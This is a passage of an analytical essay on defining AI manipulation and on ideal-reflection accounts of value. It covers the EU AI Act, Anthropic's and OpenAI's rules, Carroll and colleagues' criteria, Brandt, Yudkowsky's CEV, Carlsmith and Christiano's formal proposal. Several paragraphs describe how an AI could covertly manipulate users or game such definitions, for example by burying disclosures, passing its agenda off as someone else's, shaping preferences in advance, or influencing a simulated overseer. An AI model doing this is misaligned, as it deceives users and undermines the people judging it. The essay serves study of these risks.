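To compare the definitions, suppose the flat-hunting AI is trying to get a tenant to take the duller of two flats. It accurately tells the tenant all eight relevant facts it has about them. It also says at the start which flat it favors and that it has arranged the facts to persuade. But eight facts can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and the AI has picked the one it predicts is most likely to get the tenant to agree. The tenant would have chosen the brighter flat if given the facts in most of the other orders.

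### Influence that bypasses reason

On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine, because an image too brief to notice would lead viewers to buy a drink without weighing the choice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few everyday tactics bypass reason so completely. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it, often at length.

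Defenders can broaden the definition to include any non-rational influence on a decision. It then covers guilt trips, but also frightening pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview, which tells an employer little about what the candidate is usually like. Defenders can then count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that fear is a rational response to the pictures. This seems right about smoking, but someone now has to decide which emotions are fitting, which is the kind of question the definition was meant to settle.

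Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In his earlier work on nudges, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he doubts that a single definition can cover every case and offers two. He also separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong, since a doctor who manipulates a patient out of a serious health risk may be doing the right thing. A rule that bans manipulation in this sense needs exceptions. Defining manipulation as only illegitimate influence removes that need, but the rule must then explain what makes influence illegitimate.

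A case from the philosopher Moti Gorin is a problem for every version. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James depended on Jacques's ability to reason, so he can hardly have bypassed it. A defender could reply that James did something monstrous but not manipulative, because what was wrong was his purpose, not his method. The reply is consistent, but anyone who accepted it when writing rules for AI would need a separate rule about the purposes for which an AI may use good arguments.

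The tenant also reasons throughout, so on the strict reading the AI does not manipulate. On the loose reading it does, because a fact's place in a list is no reason to give it more weight. Under Sunstein's version the AI probably does not manipulate, since the tenant has all the relevant facts, a warning and time to think.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition therefore does not cover nagging and guilt trips, the counterexamples mentioned earlier.

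The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend the idea that manipulation is hidden. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators hide their intentions, even if their influence is visible. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they make their intentions deniable. Both accounts cover a false friend who gives self-serving advice, but neither easily covers a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants. One could call nagging pressure instead, but then a rule against manipulation would not protect people from it.

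Alan Strudler makes the more modest claim that a tactic is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Nagging is not a counterexample, because Strudler does not say that all manipulation depends on unawareness. His claim also suggests an experiment in which one explains the tactic in full and sees whether the person still makes the same choice.

The flat-hunting AI has already told the tenant that it chose the order to persuade, but not that the kitchen seems more important because it came last. If knowing the general method is enough, the influence is not hidden. Strudler's test could also clear the AI because the influence is so strong that people cannot resist it even when they understand it, which would be an uncomfortable result. Reflection did not reduce the order effects among the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, and a warning might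 not reduce them either.

### Trickery

Under Robert Noggle's 1996 definition, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. These include having true beliefs, feeling emotions that suit the situation, and attending to what matters for the choice at hand. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does this with a planted handkerchief and hints, which give Othello a false belief about his wife and unjustified jealousy.

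This definition misses some kinds of pressure. A friend who truthfully threatens to sulk creates no false belief, but most people would call the threat manipulative. Michael Cholbi's work suggests that pressure can still produce a faulty intention, by wearing down people's resistance until they form one that does not reflect their considered values. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. That covers more cases, but it does not explain why we use one word for both. Felicia Ackerman doubts that anything unites them, and argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

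Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards decide whether a mental state is faulty. Noggle uses the influencer's, so the flat-hunting AI manipulates the tenant if it puts the kitchen last to make the tenant care about it more than the AI thinks is warranted, but not if the AI thinks the kitchen matters that much. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, based on how much attention the kitchen actually deserves, regardless of the AI's opinion. But that depends on what this tenant would care about after considering the matter properly. The objective standard therefore needs the neutral baseline that a definition of manipulation was meant to make unnecessary.

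### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few practices outright. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2, 2025. Since August of that year, breaking it has carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
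- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They consequently take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator need not prove that anyone set out to distort behavior, and under the Act's preamble nobody need have intended the harm either. Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 it is broad enough to cover an AI that learned manipulative techniques in training, for instance because people rated them highly, even if its developer never wanted this.

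"Would not otherwise have taken" requires a baseline, and the Article does not specify one. The decision could be compared with what the person would have done without the AI, or with what they would have done after a fair presentation of the options. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a tenant uses an AI to choose between two flats and rents the duller one. If they would have rented neither without the AI, but would have rented the same flat after a fair account of both, then the AI caused the decision under the first comparison but not under the second.

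The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by whether the influence is open and respects people's autonomy. A persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but should be open about the system's aims, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate it and choose freely. Manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits cognitive biases, and leads people to decisions they might not have made had they been fully aware of the influence. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself manipulation.

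The flat-hunting AI falls on both sides of this distinction, since it is open and accurate but exploits a bias. A court would probably not have to resolve that, because a tenant who has all eight facts and a warning could hardly show that their ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, and renting a dull flat is not a significant harm. If an AI used the same method to lead a patient to refuse a life-saving operation, the harm would clearly be significant, and the case would depend on whether the patient's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired.

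### The rules of Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies need rules for the many conversations that do no serious harm. Anthropic describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The January 2026 text defines manipulation as influencing someone by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Like the rule for training AI described earlier, it permits evidence and argument and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also lets Claude appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it forbids techniques that exploit biases.

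A separate ban on deception covers technically true statements and selective emphasis that create a false impression, including the true but misleading arguments that persisted despite the accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments. Claude still has some choice about what to emphasize. If someone's pet has died of an illness a vet could have caught, Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

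For doubtful cases, Anthropic adds a disclosure test. It is a red flag for manipulation if Claude would not feel comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Anthropic calls this a heuristic. It wrongly flags a friend who keeps a surprise party secret, and it misses the teenager who nags for a phone, because the parents already know what the teenager is doing.

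Being willing to disclose an influence is also different from disclosing it. Disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive, so an AI that would answer honestly if asked, but is never asked, keeps more influence than one that volunteers the information.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The version published on October 29, 2026, rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

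*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that bears on proposals to aim at endorsement. According to the passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to more information or a chance to think, and may help the user reflect, for example before sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So an AI that predicts the tenant would eventually choose the duller flat may point out that flat's merits, but may not sign the lease.

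An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the most explicit rule against steering. The model must never steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or refusing to discuss controversial topics. Mowshowitz compared the new version with its predecessor and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

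Anthropic's ban on exploiting biases seems to forbid what the flat-hunting AI does, but Anthropic's disclosure test does not flag it, because the AI has told the tenant its aim and method. When a rule and a heuristic conflict, the rule should take precedence. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the verdict depends on whose agenda the AI is serving. An AI that favors the duller flat for its own reasons breaks the rule. If a letting agency built the service and told the AI to promote that flat, the agenda is the agency's, and other parts of OpenAI's document would have to limit what the agency can ask for.

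### Four measurable criteria

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger ask what researchers could measure without first deciding whether an AI has a mind. They find that notions of manipulation depend on four things.

- Incentive: whether the AI would earn more reward in training by changing the person.
- Intent: whether it behaves as though it were planning its actions for their effect on the person.
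- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the ways in which it is trying to change them.
- Harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off.

They propose that an AI manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. Like Sunstein, they don't require harm, so an AI that secretly maneuvers a smoker into quitting is manipulating, even if the result is good.

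Some of the criteria are easier to measure than others. Developers can look for an incentive by examining the reward. One way to test for intent is to change the situation so that the tenant is certain to accept the duller flat whatever order the facts come in. If the AI then stops using its original order, it had been using that order for its effect on the tenant. Researchers can get a rough measure of covertness by asking people afterward what they thought the AI was doing. Harm is the hardest to measure, because "worse off" again requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues conclude that many gaps remain, and that nobody can yet rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

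The flat-hunting AI meets the intent criterion, and also the incentive criterion if its training rewarded agreement. But it is mostly not covert, so it is not manipulative under the proposed definition.

| Definition | Does the AI manipulate the tenant? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No if strict, yes if loose | Whether any non-rational influence counts |
| Hidden influence | Probably not | The AI announced its aim and method |
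| Trickery | Unclear | How much attention the kitchen deserves |
| EU AI Act | No | Informed decision, no significant harm |
| Anthropic's rule on biases | Yes | The order exploits a bias |
| Anthropic's disclosure test | No red flag | Nothing left to disclose |
| OpenAI's 2025 rule | Yes, if the agenda is the AI's own | Who set the goal |
| Carroll and colleagues | No | Low covertness |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between manipulation and persuasion. In this case, they could agree on every fact about the conversation and still disagree. Without the announcement, the AI would clearly be manipulating the tenant under both the hidden-influence definition and Carroll and colleagues' definition, even if the tenant heard the same eight facts in the same order and chose the same flat.

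### A rule for people, a standard for training and a target

Most of these definitions work reasonably well for people. Under the hidden influence and trickery definitions, an honest person can ask whether they would mind the other person knowing what they were doing, and whether they are trying to get that person to make what they think is a mistake. The bypassing account is less useful because it forbids almost nothing if read strictly and forbids even dressing up if read loosely. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would suit a human adviser, who knows roughly what it means to exploit someone or to have an agenda. Carroll and colleagues had machines in mind, but their question about incentives also works well for a salesperson on commission. The AI Act serves a different purpose. Companies can see from its conditions what a regulator must prove, but conditions that clear also leave most everyday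 manipulation legal.

Training an AI requires people or other AIs to judge many of its replies. A judge can check whether the AI stated its aim, but not whether the user understood it. A judge can also recognize obvious trickery, such as making a user feel guilty for no reason. The EU AI Act would be a poor standard for these judgments, because an AI trained only to comply with it could manipulate people as long as it did them no significant harm.

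Anthropic wants Claude to draw on "the full richness and subtlety" of its own understanding of human ethics. That is sensible, because no list of tactics could be complete, but it makes compliance hard to verify. Anthropic acknowledges on the current web page of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI relies more on rules and worked examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

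The incentive criterion seems the most useful one for developers because they can apply it before training starts. It would have flagged both the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues trained for group approval and the flat-hunting AI scored on the tenant's approval after a year. It cannot be the whole standard, though, because it would also flag a good mathematics tutor, which earns its reward by changing its pupils.

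The definitions work much less well as targets for an AI to optimize against. An AI can satisfy a ban on hidden influence by disclosing its methods in a notice that nobody reads. The AI Act's preamble notes that harm can build up over time, but an AI that makes small changes to millions of decisions may never harm any one person in a way a regulator could prove. An AI could get around OpenAI's 2025 rule by presenting its agenda as somebody else's. A list of forbidden tactics would work no better, because Gemini shifted people's policy views by about the same amount whether or not DeepMind had instructed it to manipulate them.

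The disclosure test is especially weak here because, like aiming at approval, it depends on feelings that can be shaped. Training can make an AI comfortable explaining any tactic, and an AI that talks to someone every day can gradually get them used to being influenced, until learning of it would no longer upset them.

Incentive is harder to fake than intent or covertness because it is a property of the reward, which the AI cannot change by choosing other words. Researchers have to infer intent and covertness from what the AI does and what people notice, and an AI can alter both.

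Noggle's version of the trickery account, which judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards, also has a gap. Training that rewards an AI for promoting the duller flat may also teach it to rate that flat's kitchen highly, and if the AI is sincere about the kitchen, it isn't manipulating anyone by those standards. Hanna's objective standard would close the gap if someone could specify how much the kitchen ought to matter to this tenant. Facts about the two flats can't settle that without an account of what the tenant would want with full information and clear thinking.

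## Full information and ideal reflection: Brandt, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith

The philosopher Richard Brandt offered such an account in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt wanted to criticize people's desires without relying on anyone's opinion of what is worth wanting, so he proposed testing whether each desire lasts when exposed to the facts. If that works, there is a correct answer to how much the kitchen should matter to the tenant, which is how much it would still matter once the tenant had taken in all the relevant facts.

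### Brandt's test

In the procedure Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible, at times when they bear on a desire. The desire is rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would fade. Suppose someone refuses to rent on the ground floor because their family home was burgled when they were six. Whenever the aversion comes up, they call to mind the burglary figures for the street and the locks on the windows. The aversion was irrational if it fades, but if it persists however often they do this, it counts as rational even though it came from a single burglary.

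Brandt restricted what could bring about the change in a person's desires. The person considers facts supported by the science of the day or publicly available evidence, so they need not be omniscient. They must also think through the content of those facts. Someone who recited the multiplication table before every martini might stop wanting martinis, but that change would not count because it would not come from anything they had learned about martinis. Nobody may persuade the person, invoke authority, offer rewards or induce a mood. Brandt regarded reflection under these restrictions as value-free, and his account is the clearest early claim to a neutral process.

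These conditions prevent anyone from steering the person during the reflection, but not beforehand. Brandt took the idea from therapies in which patients lose a fear or a craving by confronting facts that conflict with it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, objects that this is conditioning and not deliberation, so the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational from irrational. The objection matters for a baseline because the new conditioning may be too weak to undo the old. A desire passes the test if a parent, an advertiser or an AI has instilled it so firmly that no fact can dislodge it, so an AI optimizing against Brandt's definition would instill desires before the test began.

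Brandt also conceded that nobody can hold every feature of every option in mind equally and at once. His advice, which the same chapter discusses, was to get as close as possible and accept that a finite mind will fall short. The tenant with eight facts about two flats could therefore choose one because the facts in its favour happened to be more vivid at the end.

### One fact, many presentations

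The philosopher David Velleman raised an objection in 1988 that applies even to a mind with unlimited capacity. A person has to represent a fact somehow, and different representations of the same fact can affect them differently. The tenant could learn that 15 vehicles pass the brighter flat every minute, or that one passes every four seconds. They could hear a recording, watch a silent film of the road or read a diary by the last person who lived there. All of these can be accurate, and we can't choose between them by asking for the facts "as vividly as possible", because the recording is vivid about the noise and the film about the headlights. Full information therefore doesn't fix a result until someone chooses how to present the facts.

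Brandt's defenders could have the tenant go through every presentation. But somebody must then decide how many minutes of recording to balance against how many pages of diary, and the medical students who saw both survival and mortality figures did not end up midway between those who saw only one. A better reply is that presentation matters less once people have direct experience, as the review of framing effects found. The tenant can stand in the road for an hour and listen. That seems a good answer for traffic, and it suggests improving on Brandt by replacing descriptions with experience wherever possible.

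### An adviser who has lived every life

Some philosophers define a person's good as what that person would want with full information, and their standard for full information is demanding. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how its requirements grow. Knowing about one option seems insufficient without knowing about the others, and facts are no use to someone who can't understand them. Even a person who understands everything about two films doesn't know how each would affect them until they have watched both. So the fully informed version of a person must have experienced all the lives open to them.

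Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Suppose a person could live as a shepherd on a remote island or as an actor in a capital city. The shepherd is content partly because she has never known anything else. An adviser who lives as the actor first will find the island dull, and so never learns what the shepherd's life is like for the shepherd. An adviser who starts on the island may find the city unbearably loud. Whoever sets the order therefore influences the verdict, much as the order of trolley cases influenced the philosophers.

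One remedy is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next, so that no life affects the experience of another, and to recover all the memories at the end. But someone who suddenly remembers hundreds of lives looks back on the island with an outlook that no shepherd has, and may misjudge life there. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Sobel also worries that, because a person's outlook changes over the years, the informed version of someone at 30 may disagree with the informed version at 60. Another of Sobel's worries is that an adviser used to a splendid existence might see ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person is better off dead.

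Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person may reasonably deny that the adviser is still them. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the laborer's life go well. Rosati doesn't insist that the adviser be strictly the same person, and allows that it could have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek advice.

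Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids the mathematics problem by defining a person's good as what their informed self would want them to want. An informed self with a trained palate needn't recommend expensive wine to an actual self who can't taste the difference. Shemmer points out, however, that the informed self needs some standard for making this adjustment. Goodwill toward the person would provide one, but goodwill means caring about the person's good, which the theory was supposed to define.

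Shemmer's own suggestion is to limit the adviser to advice that could, in principle, be justified to someone the person has reason to trust. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. Under this limit, it could not advise the actual person to convert if doing so would be unreasonable from that person's standpoint. The restriction would also be sensible for an AI adviser. It is less successful as a definition of a good life, and Shemmer concludes that it falls short of what people ordinarily mean by one.

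Sobel's critics mostly reply that he asks for too much. In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern reconstructs the argument and concludes that it requires an infallible judge of lives, a standard no ethical theory could meet. Gwern also collects replies from philosophers, including Stephen Campbell, who thinks rough comparisons between pairs of lives are good enough, as they are for flavors of ice cream, and Anton Tupa, who holds that one can know what a life is like without taking on its outlook. These replies work well for a person who wants good advice and can accept a few mistakes, but they help less if the adviser's verdict is a target for an AI, which could search for the mistakes.

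Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay co-written by crazy88, he says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he would not want an AI to count that as a reason to supply it. He suggests modeling how a person's present values would judge possible lives. Such a model could predict the addict's craving without acquiring it, and the order of the lives would not matter because nobody would have to live them in sequence. Yudkowsky also traces the worry about being better off dead to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses and feeling a loss at least twice as strongly as an equal gain. A model that scored outcomes directly would not rate an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

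This answers Sobel's point about heroin, but it may also preserve a person's mistakes. Someone who has never had a close friend may undervalue friendship until they have one, and a model based on their present values could do the same. To count the experience of friendship as informative and that of heroin as distorting, the designer needs a view about which experiences improve a person's judgment.

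### Acting only where the answers agree

Reflection might lead to different conclusions, and a designer could plan for that, as Yudkowsky (2004) does in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposes a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. This is a well-known example of indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal as whatever a process of reflection would output instead of stating the goal directly.

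In the easiest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, which is really in box B. Fred plainly wants box B. But if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program an AI, he would need years of education before he could answer, and the various people he might become would give different answers. Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong:

- Spread: what the person would want is unpredictable, because it depends on chance or is too hard to compute.
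- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other. For example, they would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance: the conclusion is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

The AI acts on wishes that many people would share, if those wishes are reasonably free of spread and muddle. Where the possible futures diverge, it leaves the options open. If there is too much disorder overall, it calls a programmer or shuts itself down rather than guessing. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI should not urge people to eat more cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

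Disagreement therefore counts as a reason for restraint, which is an advance on theories that need a single answer to every question. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace that design with a better one. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a 2016 version of CEV in which delegates representing billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI does.

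The essay co-written by crazy88 suggests a similar parliament for one person, whose members are versions of that person who developed along different paths. No member has to live several lives or forget any. But no member can compare its own life with all the others, and if most paths lead to madness, a randomly selected parliament will consist mostly of mad members. A parliament also needs voting rules. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, notes that theories which base morality on the preferences of idealized advisers also need a way to combine those preferences. The three voters who could reach any of three results could still do so if they were idealized.

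### A definition, and who chooses the routes

Restraint avoids the need for a vote, and one can turn it into a definition. Let R be the set of acceptable routes, meaning the ways of reflecting that count as fair, and let E(r) be everything the person endorses at the end of route r. The person endorses x, in the sense that matters to the AI, only if

x ∈ E(r) for every r in R.

Yudkowsky's rule is looser than this because it weighs the strength of agreement instead of requiring unanimity. The strict version makes the logic easier to see.

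Suppose Nadia is considering some changes to her life, and an AI can predict what she would conclude after each of four ways of deliberating. She could study the facts and then talk to friends, or talk to friends first. She could read alone for a year. Or she could do the same reading plus a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a novel like this as an example.

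| Change | Facts, then friends | Friends, then facts | Reading alone | Reading with the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat her high blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give a tenth of her income to charity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move to be near her daughter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Retire early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If only the first route is acceptable, Nadia endorses all four changes. If the second is also acceptable, she no longer endorses early retirement. Adding the third rules out the move as well, and adding the novel leaves only the treatment. Her character and the facts are the same throughout.

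The definition has some good properties. Adding a route can never make Nadia endorse more, so an AI cannot manufacture approval by inventing new ways for her to reflect. It also gains nothing by listing one route ten times in slightly different forms, as it could if only 90% of routes had to agree. And if every route ends in a consistent set of views, the views common to all routes are consistent too. The drawback is that the person with three conflicting beliefs about fish and angling endorses none of them, since none survives in every order.

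Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of routes grows. If each of 20 routes independently had a 95% chance of endorsing a change, all 20 would endorse it only 36% of the time. Longer reflection may make this worse. One commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between agreeing and extrapolating, argues that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates. Another would first find out what people agree on and extrapolate only from that. Extrapolating first could easily give different results from finding agreement first, so a designer also has to choose the order.

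The main weakness is that removing a route can create endorsement. Someone who wants Nadia to retire early only needs to get the second route disqualified, and could reasonably argue that friends who speak first exert undue pressure. Someone who wants to stop the gift to charity can insist that a fair inquiry doesn't ban books. Even restraint favors one side, because if the routes endorse neither moving nor staying, the AI does nothing and Nadia stays where she is.

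Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions may lead to different end points. He worries that programmers will flip through definitions to find one that suits them, which he calls "gerrymandering". He would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). An AI that could choose any set of routes from twenty candidates would have about 20 bits, because there are more than a million such sets.

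### Choosing the procedure

Whether the novel belongs on the list depends on whether one asks Nadia before or after she reads it. Nadia, who is generous, would call it brainwashing today, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Anyone who excludes the novel because generosity is worth keeping is relying on one of the values that the reflection was supposed to reveal.

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this problem is general. He contrasted people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a fixed place in its code. Engineers could make the robot smarter and check that its goal had not changed, but they would not need to idealize the robot to find out its goal, because they could read it in the code. Human values are a tangle of wishes, habits and intuitions, and idealized reflection is meant to produce something coherent from them. On this view,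 a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test the procedure by asking whether it preserves those values.

There is also no independent truth to test the reflection against. *Against utilitarianism* quotes a related point David Enoch made in 2005. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and there would be no such reason to charge it. Likewise, if someone's reflection determines what is good for them, it is unclear why careful reflection should have more authority than careless reflection.

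Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. The first is to find one that is best regardless of what anyone values. Full information is the most promising candidate, since a person who has it has nothing left to learn. But it doesn't settle how to weigh an elegant principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it, or why judgments made calmly should count for more than those made in passion. A being with full information might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It prefers a world of tiny mirrors and flowing light to one of happy puppies, and cannot explain why in terms he could understand. He cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

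The second way is to use the person's present views to choose the method of reflection. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to want. Treating these views as final also rules out criticizing them, although they may be mistaken. If Nadia learned that her favorite method would lead her to stop caring about her daughter, she might reasonably start to doubt it. Other people would happily choose a method that made their errors permanent.

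Appealing instead to the procedure a person would choose after improving their views is circular, because it leaves open how they should improve them. The approval of the people who come out of a procedure isn't enough to justify it, since thorough brainwashing can also win their approval. Longer or more careful reflection doesn't end the regress. Someone who proposes that ten copies of a person think for a thousand years would still have to justify using ten copies rather than a hundred, and say who checks their work.

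I think the argument succeeds against Brandt's claim that reflection can be value-free, at least where different routes of reflection lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith concludes from it that people must partly create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical version of them can do this for them. This leaves a practical problem for an AI that aims at endorsement, since the AI may influence the person while they choose.

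### Whether partial agreement is enough

The best defense of ideal reflection is that it can be useful without giving a complete answer. Most useful concepts are vague. For example, there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes to be bald. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or producing as much helium as possible. If nearly all of them would reject a world, he has good reason to avoid it, whatever else they disagree about. He adds that people who can't agree on a voting rule may still agree to reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

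That may be most of what matters for AI. The essay co-written by crazy88 points out that a philosopher's definition of value has to give the correct answer in every case, while Yudkowsky's proposal only has to find out what people value accurately enough to produce a decent future. For example, four very different routes all lead to treating Nadia's blood pressure, so an AI could safely remind her to see a doctor even if nobody ever settled the status of the novel.

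How far real reflection converges is an open question. The deliberative polls in Dallas and Pennsylvania used the same general method and mostly moved opinions in the same direction, but sometimes left them far apart. Routes that differed as much as Nadia's would be a harder test of convergence.

The routes also disagree on many of the questions where an adviser has the most room to steer. An AI can decline to tell the tenant which flat to take, but it still has to mention one flat first. Even when the routes agree, their agreement is good evidence only if they do not share a flaw. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that every version of a person would adopt it on the way to full information. Agreement could also have a more ordinary cause. If an AI has spent ten years teaching someone to admire sunny kitchens, every route starts from a person who admires them, so all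 the routes may agree.

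## Protected deliberation: Christiano's proposals of 2012 and 2021

An AI gains nothing by shaping someone's tastes if its goal depends on the verdict of a copy of that person made beforehand. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, used this idea to define an exact goal for an AI. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) places a mathematical model of one particular person in a hypothetical setting with unlimited computing power. The AI must maximize whatever value that person would output after deliberating. Christiano wanted to define this value in code that would produce it if anyone could run it for long enough, whereas Yudkowsky had described coherent extrapolated volition in words.

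### The person, the computer and the number

The definition starts with a volunteer and a great deal of data about their brain. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the model of the person as the simplest system that matches the data. Simplicity matters because countless programs match any set of recordings. A program that only stored the recordings as a list would match them perfectly but could not predict what the volunteer would do next. A shorter program that generates the same data has probably captured something about how the brain works.

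The simplest match may model more than the person, though. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already warned that the shortest description of someone's behavior might describe the whole universe they live in, or a simulation run by a more powerful agent, who could then decide what the "person" says. In the second case, the isolation would fail before the deliberation began.

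The model person works at a terminal connected to an imaginary computer with unlimited memory. It could simply run the programming language Python, without the limits of real machines. The person can use it to copy themselves, simulate other people or run whole artificial worlds. They could also freeze the computer forever by starting a calculation that never ends. A time limit would prevent that, but it would also rule out very long calculations that the person might need. Christiano therefore wanted to allow those calculations and accept that no safeguard would be complete.

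At the end the person outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI can affect this number, even though it is defined by mathematics, because the person is free to make it depend on what the AI does. Suppose the person concludes, after long thought, that curing malaria matters a great deal. They could finish with a program that works out how the AI behaves in our world and returns 0.9 if the AI cures malaria and 0.2 if it doesn't. An AI that understood this would try to cure malaria.

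Nobody could run the whole process, but the AI only has to reason about its probable result. People can do this too: someone who has never met the volunteer can still guess that torture would score badly.

### Whether the AI has a way in

The program takes no input from the real world, and its output is a fixed mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of pi. The AI therefore can't send the hypothetical person a message or choose which facts they see. Of the four meanings of "neutral", this setting most directly addresses "no steering", and it shields deliberation from outsiders at least as well as any process described so far.

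When the proposal came out, the computer scientist Wei Dai identified a way the AI might influence the deliberation. The person inside will think about the AI outside, since a number that ignored the AI's behavior would give the AI no reason to do anything. A general who drops a plan of attack after predicting the enemy's response has been influenced by the enemy before the enemy has done anything. Dai called this kind of influence acausal control. If the person predicts that the AI would behave very well under an easy scoring rule and badly under a demanding one, that is a reason to choose the easy rule. An AI that understood this could become the kind of system that fits the prediction. Dai at first thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

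Another participant replied that the AI has no control over people who refuse to listen to it. Such people could avoid simulating the AI until they knew how to do so safely, as they would need to with any dangerous AI. Dai accepted this. Christiano added that, when deciding how to score the AI, the people inside could simulate it and watch it reason about them.

These replies make the danger manageable, but they also make the isolation incomplete. The people inside have to let the AI's behavior affect their thinking at some point, so their protection depends on choosing that moment well. They do have unlimited time and computing power, which no real person facing a persuasive AI would have.

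Dai also doubted that a real AI could reason about the definition at all. If the definition contained the brain data only in scrambled form, with instructions to recover it by trying every possibility, we could still predict that the person would condemn torture, because we know the data came from a human. An AI working from the formula alone could not predict this. Even unscrambled brain data might be nearly as useless to an AI without enough computing power to build a working model of the brain. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or just ask people.

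### Alone with an unlimited computer

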